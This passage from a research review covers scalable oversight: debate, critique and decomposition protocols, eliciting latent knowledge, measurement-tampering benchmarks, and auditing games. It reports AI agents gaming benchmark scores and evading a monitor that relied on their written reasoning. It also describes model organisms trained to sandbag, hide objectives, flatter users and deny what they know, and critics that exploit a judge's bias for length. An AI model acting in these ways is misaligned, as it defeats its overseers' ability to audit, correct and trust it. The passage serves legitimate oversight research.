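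The August study directly tested this objection. When agents hill-climbed on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, it closed the gap by 2.0% on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Three larger teams, each working on a single jailbreak benchmark, also made almost no difference on benchmarks they had not seen. Hill-climbing on several benchmarks at once gave much better results, so the objection holds for single benchmarks but is too strong as a general rule.

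Even with several benchmarks, raising the benchmark score beyond a certain point brought little or no further improvement in an audit. For two failures, Chen and colleagues used Petri to audit methods from the bottom, middle and top of the benchmark ranking. Petri scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a method near the middle 5.4 and the top-ranked method 5.7. On prompt injection, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The study audited only four methods per failure, too few to show whether the benefit had stopped or only slowed. In Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models, much heavier optimisation eventually made the true score fall.

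A benchmark can also reward the wrong solution from the start. In one week-long run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. The highest-scoring method got 48.0, compared with 21.6 for the eventual winner, but it made the model refuse more harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and set a limit on such refusals. That limit accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without it, they would have chosen a less helpful model and recorded it as much safer.

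Cheating was rarer in August than the April results might suggest. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions, so they could no longer fit their answers to individual test examples. A monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly for resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by luck, and none of the flagged methods were included in the reported results. But 2.4% is a lower bound, because the monitor relied partly on agents describing their cheating in their written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not describe it so openly.

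Arcadia Impact, which runs similar experiments, reports in *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* that agents often resubmitted near-identical work once they decided a score was noisy. On one open-ended writing task, they made about 150 submissions and barely changed the content. In the most successful of the three case studies, the agents reached the top score almost immediately. Since they could not raise it further, they built harder tests of their own and used them to improve the method. They did much the same when the researchers repeated the run. Three cases are too few to show that removing a score generally helps, but they suggest that a visible score can draw agents away from the research it is supposed to measure.

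Designing evaluations does look like the bottleneck, and the work continues after the agents start. *Takes on automating alignment*, which favours giving agents more alignment tasks to optimise, recommends keeping validation data where they cannot reach it. That may not be enough, because the agents in the April experiment had no access to the labels but still recovered some of them from the scores. The final test should be a task that neither the agents nor the researchers have used to choose a method. Once its result has been used to choose one, the task is part of the search and can no longer serve as the final test.

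People therefore have to keep producing new tasks with answers they trust. They could do this in both studies because they understood the tasks and could read the agents' methods. But Bowkis and colleagues worry that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that nobody detects. *Alignment is not solved* compares alignment research on models whose work people can no longer follow to raising the score on a test that researchers can't inspect or fully trust.

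## Do debate, critique and breaking up tasks help a weaker judge?

Weak-to-strong training uses a weak supervisor's judgments as they are, while debate, critique and decomposition are meant to improve those judgments, usually by having capable models help the judge. Most experiments on these methods compare the judge's accuracy with and without that help.

### One adviser or two

In debate, two AI systems argue before a judge. Irving and colleagues based the method on the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so the honest system should tend to win.

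The simplest baseline is direct question-answering, in which the judge answers without help. But a judge who has read a debate has more information, so beating this baseline may show only that information is useful. Most researchers therefore also compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can ask questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces consultancy to a 2023 study by Julian Michael and colleagues. Experimenters usually assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time. In Michael's study, many of the judges' mistakes happened because the adviser obscured relevant evidence that an opponent in a debate could have pointed out.

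Consultancy is an easy baseline to beat when the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. A judge who always trusts the adviser will then be right half the time, even if the adviser would nearly always have defended the correct answer when given the choice. Open consultancy is a harder baseline because it lets the adviser choose which answer to defend. A capable model usually chooses correctly, so a trusting judge does well.

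### From six pixels to hidden stories

Irving and colleagues first tested debate in 2018 with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that had learned to recognise a digit from only six pixels. Two agents saw the whole image, claimed different digits and took turns revealing a pixel. They chose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. If the image shows a 9 and the dishonest agent claims it is a 4, the honest agent can reveal a pixel from the stroke that closes the top of the 9. The judge was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% with debate. This comparison overstates the benefit of debate, because the judge had to choose among ten digits when given random pixels but only between two in a debate.

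In the first tests with people, in 2022, reading arguments for two competing answers did not make judges more accurate. Alicia Parrish and colleagues used QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. People who knew the story wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and judges who had not read the whole story chose between the two answers. Adding a round of counter-arguments did not help either.

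Michael and colleagues then hid the story from the judge completely and had skilled human debaters argue over several rounds, quoting from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges scored 88% with debate and 60% without help, while model judges scored 76% and 48%. Judges also did better when the debaters were more persuasive.

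Hiding the text from the judge favours debate because the story often contains a sentence that settles the question. The honest debater only has to find and quote it, the software confirms that the quotation is real, and the judge has to do little more than read it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that part of the gain came from retrieving evidence and not from better checking. A supervisor facing a proof that is too hard to follow can already see the whole proof, and there may be no single line that settles whether it is right.

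Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, came closer to that problem by adding tasks such as mathematics, with weaker language models as judges. Debate's lead over consultancy was smaller on the tasks without text hidden from the judge. According to Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, debate did not consistently beat direct question-answering on these tasks. It could lower accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. One explanation is that a very weak judge can't follow the arguments, while a judge as capable as the debaters has little to learn from them.

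### Problems with nothing hidden

Elasky and colleagues studied when debate helps a judge that has access to all the information. A stronger model, the proposer, solved either a competitive programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which requires working out an abstract rule and applying it to a grid. A weaker model saw the problem and the solution and judged whether the solution was correct. In the debate condition, a second copy of the stronger model acted as critic. The critic could agree with the solution, and the baseline was open consultancy, so neither setup required a model to argue against its own assessment of the answer.

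The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that approves them all is 70% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only about 41%.

| Stronger model | Judge | Task | Debate minus consultancy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
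| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In a review of correct verdicts from the full debates, these judges had worked through the problem themselves at least 91% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so 31% of the time, compared with 82% without a critic, and it tended to summarise what the critic had said. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the two conditions always appeared together, so the study can't show whether either alone would be enough.

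Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, debate lowered the judge's rate of accepting wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting wrong solutions is especially harmful in training. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and later rebuttals rarely changed the verdict. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit from a single independent critique.

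Elasky and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the critic is better than the judge. This check is easy for programs with reliable tests. For work that nobody can grade, developers would have to run it on easier tasks and hope that the result carries over to the harder ones.

### Why judge accuracy can mislead

Judge accuracy depends partly on the protocol and partly on how often the adviser lies. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, illustrate this with OpenTrust, a deliberately useless protocol in which the adviser chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. In their trial, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would give a judge accuracy above 90% without any oversight. If a future model had a reason to lie, the judge would still believe everything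 it said.

They propose measuring how much better an adviser does by telling the truth. The experimenter runs the protocol twice on the same question, once with the adviser arguing for the true answer and once for the false one. The agent score difference (ASD) is:

ASD = log(judge's confidence in the true answer when the adviser argues for it) − log(judge's confidence in the false answer when the adviser argues for that)

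Suppose the judge ends up 80% confident in the true answer after an adviser argues for it, and 60% confident in the false answer after the same adviser argues for that instead. The ASD is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The adviser scores slightly higher by arguing for the true answer, but the judge still favours the false answer when the adviser argues for it. If the judge's confidence in the false answer were only 20%, the ASD would be about 1.39. Under OpenTrust, both confidences are 100% and the ASD is zero.

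Judge accuracy can hide these differences. If the adviser tells the truth on 90% of questions, the judge with an ASD of 0.29 and the OpenTrust judge are both right 90% of the time, because both accept whatever the adviser says. The ASD doesn't depend on how often the adviser lies, so researchers can use it to compare protocols that otherwise require different assumptions about the adviser's honesty.

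Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 primary-school maths problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and stronger models as advisers, some with a calculator. Their reported results use a version of the score without logarithms, which is twice the difference between the two confidences and so has a maximum of 2.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
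| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

When the judge works alone, the score measures how much an adviser would gain by agreeing with what the judge already thinks. Debate scores far higher than consultancy, but its lead over the unaided judge is equivalent to only 7 to 9 percentage points of confidence. Being able to question the adviser seems to have made this judge easier to manipulate. A protocol can therefore beat consultancy easily and still add little to what the judge can do alone.

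The experiment was small, with one judge model and simple problems. The ASD also relies on models that lie when told to, and a model that lies without being told to might do it differently. Because the ASD is an average, a protocol could score well on it and still fail badly on a few important questions.

### Advisers who can change their minds

In July 2026, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reported that cooperation worked better than debate. In its protocol, two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step on which they differ. Over up to five turns, each can keep its answer or adopt the other's. The judge then reads the exchange and answers.

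The study used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two advisers was right at the start. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B. These are the average scores:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two advisers who argue separately | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| The more accurate adviser alone | 64.6% |

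Picking one of the two advisers at random would give 50%, so the debates did not help these judges tell which side was right. Disagreement resolution did better, but the judges contributed little. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini adopted their shared answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed.

The 62.1% therefore mainly measures how often two models that are trying to be right can settle a disagreement correctly. That is useful, but as oversight it is close to OpenTrust, because the judge would also have accepted a false answer if both advisers had settled on it. The study assumes that the advisers generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. Even then, the benefit depended on the pair. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, disagreement resolution scored 67.6% and separate arguments scored 54.6%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, disagreement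 resolution scored 56.5% and separate arguments scored 59.3%.

### When the verdict becomes a reward

None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's verdicts. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class this way on competition-style maths problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

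In the baseline, the judge read each solution and its verdict was the reward. In the debate version, the model under training also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. The judge gave eight separate verdicts on each exchange. If six favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions became less accurate, the pattern that Gao and colleagues had found with reward models. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% against 72.6% for the baseline. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between the baseline and that model. This figure starts from the baseline's score instead of the supervisor's (here the judge, which solved 66.7% of the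 problems on its own), so it is not comparable with the PGRs of Burns and colleagues.

The stability matters more than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and soon won almost every exchange, because the judge favoured length. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless the rules prevent it. In a separate 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, also on maths, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Word limits address one known bias, but they also stop the critic from explaining a complicated error properly. The capability gap was also modest, since the model started slightly below the judge's level and overtook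 it during training.

### Critique without a debate

A critic with no opponent can also help a judge. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws in summaries that other people had written to mislead. Larger models wrote better criticisms, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

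OpenAI applied critique to computer code in 2024 with a model called CriticGPT. For naturally occurring mistakes in model-written code, reviewers preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. It also caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. But it sometimes reported problems that did not exist, and a judge who can't check the code may be unable to recognise these false alarms.

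In those studies the critic was a capable model helping people. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) instead had a weak model criticise a stronger one. The critic can point out a missing condition, for example, without solving the problem itself, and the stronger model then revises its answer. With Phi-4-mini criticising the larger Phi-4, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. On GPQA Diamond it rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, which is about three more questions out of 198.

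Much of the gain on IFEval may have come from having a second try. The researchers also tested harmful critiques, choosing ones that had previously turned a right answer into a wrong one when such critiques were available. They counted a task as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded. The strong model solved 77.8% of tasks without revising, 90.8% after ordinary critiques and 88.0% after the harmful ones. The study had no condition in which the model revised without a critique, so its results can't separate the effect of the critiques from the effect of a second try.

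Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to answer as if they had already received a useful critique. On a separate set of GPQA questions, accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training. They kept a critique for training only if the revised answer was correct, which requires the answer key that a weak supervisor is supposed to lack.

### Breaking a task into pieces

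Decomposition gives the judge smaller questions instead of better arguments. Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification in 2018 on five algorithmic tasks, with a simple program in place of the human. One task was to find where an item ends up after the same shuffle is applied many times. The program can split 64 shuffles into two sets of 32, use the model to find where the item is after the first set, and then use it again to find where the second set moves the item from there. The model trains on the combined answer and gradually learns to answer longer questions directly. The model learned all five tasks without being given correct answers to the hard questions, although it needed somewhat more training than a model that had them.

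These tasks split perfectly, because two correct half-answers always give a correct whole. In 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues tried a task that splits less cleanly, training a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short sections, then combined those summaries into summaries of longer stretches, until one covered the entire book. People could judge each step without reading the book, by comparing a summary with the text or summaries it was based on. When people who had read the book rated the final summaries, about 5% matched the average quality of a human-written one.

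The method made supervision much cheaper, but most of the summaries were well below human quality. One likely reason is that a detail in chapter two may not seem important until chapter twenty, so a summary of chapter two can leave it out and still look good to someone who has read only that chapter.

### Do model judges behave like human ones?

Most of the recent experiments use language models as judges because the models are cheap and fast. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues compared model judges with human judges. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten scientific and technological developments, such as nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements for three rounds. Each participant chose a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

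| Human judges | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate moved 19 people from a wrong answer to the right one and four the other way, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.028). But the group started below the 50% expected from guessing, and its final score, 53 out of 92, was not much above it. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 9% of the time. Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs but did not make these participants reliable judges. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

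Carro and colleagues also say the benefit transfers to related subtopics. In their test of this, a person might read a debate about American policy on supersonic flight and then answer a question about an aircraft accident. The evidence does not establish transfer. The 58.4% accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, with p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests and a confidence interval from 49% to 67%. They argue that the two debate groups finished with almost the same accuracy, but the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. With 89 people, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

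Combining the votes of three participants who had read the same debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% for individuals to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

Results for model judges were mixed. Without special instructions, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Three other leading models showed no significant change.

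The paper's title contrasts humans who correct their judgments with models that do not, but the two groups started at very different levels of accuracy. The leading models already answered most questions correctly, so they had little room to improve. Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was far more accurate than people were after theirs rose. To create mistaken judges, the researchers instructed models to hold a false general belief about the topic. With that instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell during the debates from 13.1% to 8.1%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. A model told to hold a belief may stick to it because of the instruction, so its failure to change its answers is weak evidence about how it would treat a mistake of its own.

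Replacing people with models can therefore change the result in either direction. Khan and colleagues' model judges gained 28 points from debate, as much as the human judges did, because the story was hidden from both. On questions about public facts, a model judge may already be able to answer correctly, and the experiment then tests whether debate can make it switch to a wrong answer. Human and model judges also have different weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues' training study limited criticisms to 150 words because Flash Lite favored long ones, and a critic trained against people might exploit a different weakness. That study used only model judges, and Carro and colleagues did not train their debaters, so neither experiment shows how well people would judge a model that had learned to persuade them.

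## Can tests recover something a model knows or wants but does not report?

A debate judge relies on what the models say. If a model's internal computation already contains the right answer, a supervisor might get it more directly by reading that computation or training the model to report it. Researchers call the problem of getting such answers eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). To test an ELK method, they usually build a model organism, a model trained to have a known flaw.

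### A diamond that may not be there

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose forecast looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of these might let a thief take the diamond while the camera shows a false picture. Its forecast would look just as good. But the predictor could hardly forecast the false picture without also predicting that something would interfere with the camera, so that information must be somewhere in its computation.

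An obvious remedy is to train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People can supply correct answers only for cases they understand, such as a robbery in plain view or a clumsy attempt to cover the camera. Two different reporters would get all of these right: a "direct translator", which converts the predictor's information about the diamond into an answer, and a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the video. If a sophisticated plan removes the diamond and produces a perfect fake picture, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is still there.

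Both reporters get a perfect score in training, so the score doesn't favor the honest one. If people mislabel a few cases, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works in the worst case. They reject a method if they can describe a plausible model on which it would produce the human simulator. Experiments are an easier test because they measure only how well a method does on models that researchers can build today.

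### A model that gives Bob the wrong answer

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name Bob did. In the addition task, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so the model should label 58 + 23 = 91 false for Alice and true for Bob. The researchers trained eight base models on each of 12 question sets, making 96 quirky models.

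The test evaluates a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text). In the hardest version, the probe trains only on Alice's easiest questions, with correct labels, and then has to judge the hardest questions in Bob's prompts. It would answer these correctly if it had learned to read the correct answer from the activations, but if it had learned to predict the model's output it would be wrong, like the human simulator.

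The score is the AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained to copy Bob's answers averaged 0.53 on Bob's hard questions, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 0.87 on Alice's. The best method reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions, closing about three-quarters of the gap between those two scores. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it closed 89% of the gap.

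Probes on the network's middle layers tended to track the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to output. Mallen and colleagues chose the layer using only Alice's questions, so the choice did not require knowing where Bob was wrong.

They also tried two methods that learn without labels, and so should suit questions that nobody can label. These methods look for a pattern in the activations that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. They closed only 15% and 36% of the gap when trained on all the questions, compared with 54% each when trained on Alice's easy ones. A more modest method flagged suspicious answers without correcting them. It used a detector that had learned what the activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions, and could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

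These results show that a model can carry the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. They are weaker evidence about the vault, because the same training that taught the model Bob's mistakes also taught it to give Alice the truth, which may have kept the truth unusually easy to read inside the model. Bob's rules are also much simpler than a person's reasoning about a video.

### Sensors that can show a false success

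*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a list containing a diamond. A "robber" and a "protector" then change things, and three sensors check the contents for shine, hardness and the word "Diamond". In one program, the robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the protector rewrites the shine and word sensors so that they always report a diamond. All three sensors then indicate success even though the diamond is gone.

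The method under test receives the programs and the sensor readings, along with a label identifying a trusted set of simple programs on which the readings are right. For the remaining programs, it does not receive the diamond's true location. Its score is the probability that it ranks a random real success above a random fake one.

Three other datasets have the same structure. One contains stories written by GPT-4 in which an AI has to make a profit and may fool the auditor instead. Another is an artificial text-editing puzzle. The third contains computer programs and their tests, and a wrong program can pass some of these tests. For example, a function that should add two numbers but doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

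One technique starts from cases where the sensors disagree, since a failed attempt at tampering may fool only some of them. Researchers train a probe to recognise these cases, then check whether it also reacts to successful tampering. This worked best on the stories, though far from perfectly, and beat simple methods on the text puzzle. On the stories, a probe trained only on trusted cases tended to rank fake successes above real ones. No technique helped much with the computer programs and their tests. Four techniques beat the simple methods on the diamond task, but the paper is inconsistent about the margin. According to its text, none came close to a model trained on the true answers, but its summary table lists all four as coming close.

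No AI learned to tamper in these experiments, because the researchers wrote or generated the examples themselves. Roger and colleagues call the diamond task their least realistic. The test-passing programs are closer to a problem developers have, but the method is given the tests alongside the program, which is unusual. The disagreement technique works only if some attempts at tampering fail, and a very capable system's attempts might rarely fail.

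### Looking for an unknown objective

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and auditors who know nothing about the objective investigate the model and try to identify it. Unlike the supervisor in the vault example, the auditors don't know what to ask. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game with a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

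*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how one such target, a public copy of that model, was made. Its makers used invented documents, demonstrations of the behaviour, and further training to stop the model from disclosing it. The copy has 52 separate behaviours, all serving the one objective.

In another 2025 game, by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, one side trained models to underperform on purpose and the other had to identify them. Ten detection methods could not do so reliably.

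Human teams are expensive, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. AuditBench therefore uses an AI agent as the auditor and 56 models as targets, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Each behaviour appears in four models because Sheshadri and colleagues used two methods to instil it (training on example conversations or on documents describing it) and combined each with two methods of training the model not to confess.

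The agent can chat with the target and use one extra tool. It then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any matches the planted behaviour. This standard is generous, since a real auditor would still have to work out which of the ten was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Target continues plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
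| Target continues an answer whose opening the auditor wrote | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Altering the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the target's outputs. They did well because a second model generated many varied prompts for them. When the agent had to write its own prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat. The agent never tried the plain-text tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

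Tools that read activations sometimes gave the auditing agent a good clue, but the agent did not always turn it into the right hypothesis. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can interpret. With a model that cheated on impossible programming problems, the same tool pointed to programming contests, but the agent went on asking general questions about coding.

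The target model's training affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, and 22.2% of the time on models trained on example conversations with the stronger training against confession. On the latter models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

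### Training models to confess

Shenoy and colleagues tried to make the model itself report what it had learned. They trained hundreds of copies of one model, each with a different known behaviour. They then trained a single small set of extra weights, the introspection adapter, that made each copy describe its behaviour when asked. An auditor can attach the same adapter to a new copy whose behaviour is unknown.

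Shenoy and colleagues report that the AuditBench agent succeeded 59% of the time with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best tool that reads activations. Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their plain-text tool, so the adapter's lead may be only about one point.

The adapter was less successful on the copy of Marks's model, where it brought out 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with two when the researchers questioned the model without it. The model's answers never mentioned the objective behind all 52, which was to raise its reward-model score. An auditor might therefore correct the 16 behaviours and leave their cause in place.

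The adapter also tends to make a model confess to one of the behaviours used to train the adapter, even when the model has none of them. On Taylor's underperforming models, 33.0% of answers described some kind of deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of answers from comparable models without that behaviour. That difference could help an auditor decide which models to examine more closely, though a single confession is weak evidence.

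### Are planted flaws too easy to find?

The main criticism of these tests is that a flaw someone trained in deliberately may be easier to find than one that arose by itself, because training on a narrow topic can leave an obvious trace. Julian Minder and colleagues compared the activations of narrowly trained models with those of the originals, and found that amplifying the average difference was often enough to reveal the topic of the training. A similar trace may explain one of AuditBench's successes. When the model that praised Anthropic researchers had to write the user's next message, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed what was in its training data. A flaw that emerged gradually from varied training might not leave such a trace.

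Some planted secrets can also be recovered without reading the model's activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user being a woman, while denying that they knew it. The methods that did best on all three kinds of secret wrote the start of the model's reply and let the model continue. *Pando* (2026) argues that benchmarks like AuditBench make it hard to tell whether reading activations adds anything, because they do not limit how many questions the auditor can ask. Its models follow a known decision tree, and it controls the number of questions and whether the model explains itself.

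The usual reply is that varied training and blind auditors reduce the worry. Sheshadri and colleagues argue that nobody knows which training method produces the best imitation of a future model, so a tool should have to work on models trained in many ways. Blind auditors can't tailor their search to the answer, but blinding them doesn't remove the traces that training leaves, so the reply depends mostly on varied training.

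Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to train a quirk into a model affects how easily tools can find it. They planted three harmless quirks in small models: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military conversations. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that different versions showed the same quirk about equally often. Any large difference in how easily a tool found the quirk would then come mainly from the training method.

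Detection rates varied widely with the training method. One tool was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in new models trained on those models' ordinary answers. The most realistic of the seven methods, which mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, usually produced some of the hardest quirks to find. Simply adding unrelated data did not reliably make the quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using the oracle, it made the quirk harder to find in two and easier in two, and it had little effect in the other four.

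This supports the criticism more than the reply. A benchmark with many training methods covers a range of difficulty, but it can't show where in that range a natural flaw would fall. Here, the more realistic methods were mostly at the hard end. The models had only about a billion parameters and the quirks were trivial, so the effect's size could differ in larger models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) suggests optimising model organisms for several qualities at once and checking whether their activations and written reasoning look natural.

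### Secrets the experimenters did not plant

A more direct approach is to find models that already conceal something. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used Chinese models that give false or evasive answers on topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have some of the knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions and chose 90 that one of the Chinese models tended to answer inaccurately. They compiled over 1,500 true facts from an uncensored model's answers and scored each method by how many of these facts it could get a censored model to state.

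One Qwen model revealed 26% of the facts about censored topics over ten ordinary answers to each question. After training on examples of honesty unrelated to those topics, it revealed 73%. Those examples did not contain the facts, so the model must already have learned them. Even training on ordinary chat data made the model more truthful, which suggests that part of the effect came from disrupting the censorship rather than teaching honesty.

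Only some of the methods from the planted tests also worked here. Plain-text continuation, the best tool in AuditBench, was again among the best and also worked on much larger models such as DeepSeek-R1. Having the model write the user's next message, AuditBench's second-best tool, made answers less honest than using no method at all. Sparse autoencoders, which Szablewski and colleagues say helped teams in Marks's game, mostly picked up features tied to the words already in the text. A censored model asked to judge its own answer as if another model had written it detected falsehoods almost as well as an uncensored model did.

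So success on planted secrets is some guide to success elsewhere, but an unreliable one. The comparison is also loose, because AuditBench requires finding an unknown behaviour, while Casademunt and colleagues try to recover facts on a known topic. Developers also trained the censorship in, so it is natural only in the sense that nobody created it for the test.

Shenoy and colleagues have limited evidence on flaws that are already present. When they added a behaviour after training the adapter, the model reported it in 22–26% of answers. When the behaviour was in the model from the start, and so in every copy used to train the adapter, the rate fell to 8–10%. The adapter therefore works better on recent changes than on behaviours that were already there, which could include a developer's worst problem. The two behaviours tested were also planted.

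Another option is to get the ground truth from an experiment on the model's ordinary behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses counterfactual experiments to evaluate explanations of a model's behaviour. It notes that it is unclear whether gains on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones. In *Foundation Models for Oversight* (2026), Steinhardt plans to train an oversight model on many experiments written as code. For example, a program can check for deliberate underperformance by giving a model the same tasks with and without a note saying that it is being evaluated, then measuring the drop in quality. Running the program supplies the answer, so nobody has to plant the flaw. Steinhardt hopes that any well-defined question about a model can take this form, including whether it has an objective it would not admit to. That question is much harder to turn into an experiment,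 because someone first has to decide what behaviour would reveal the objective.

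## Where can correct answers come from when no human can supply them?

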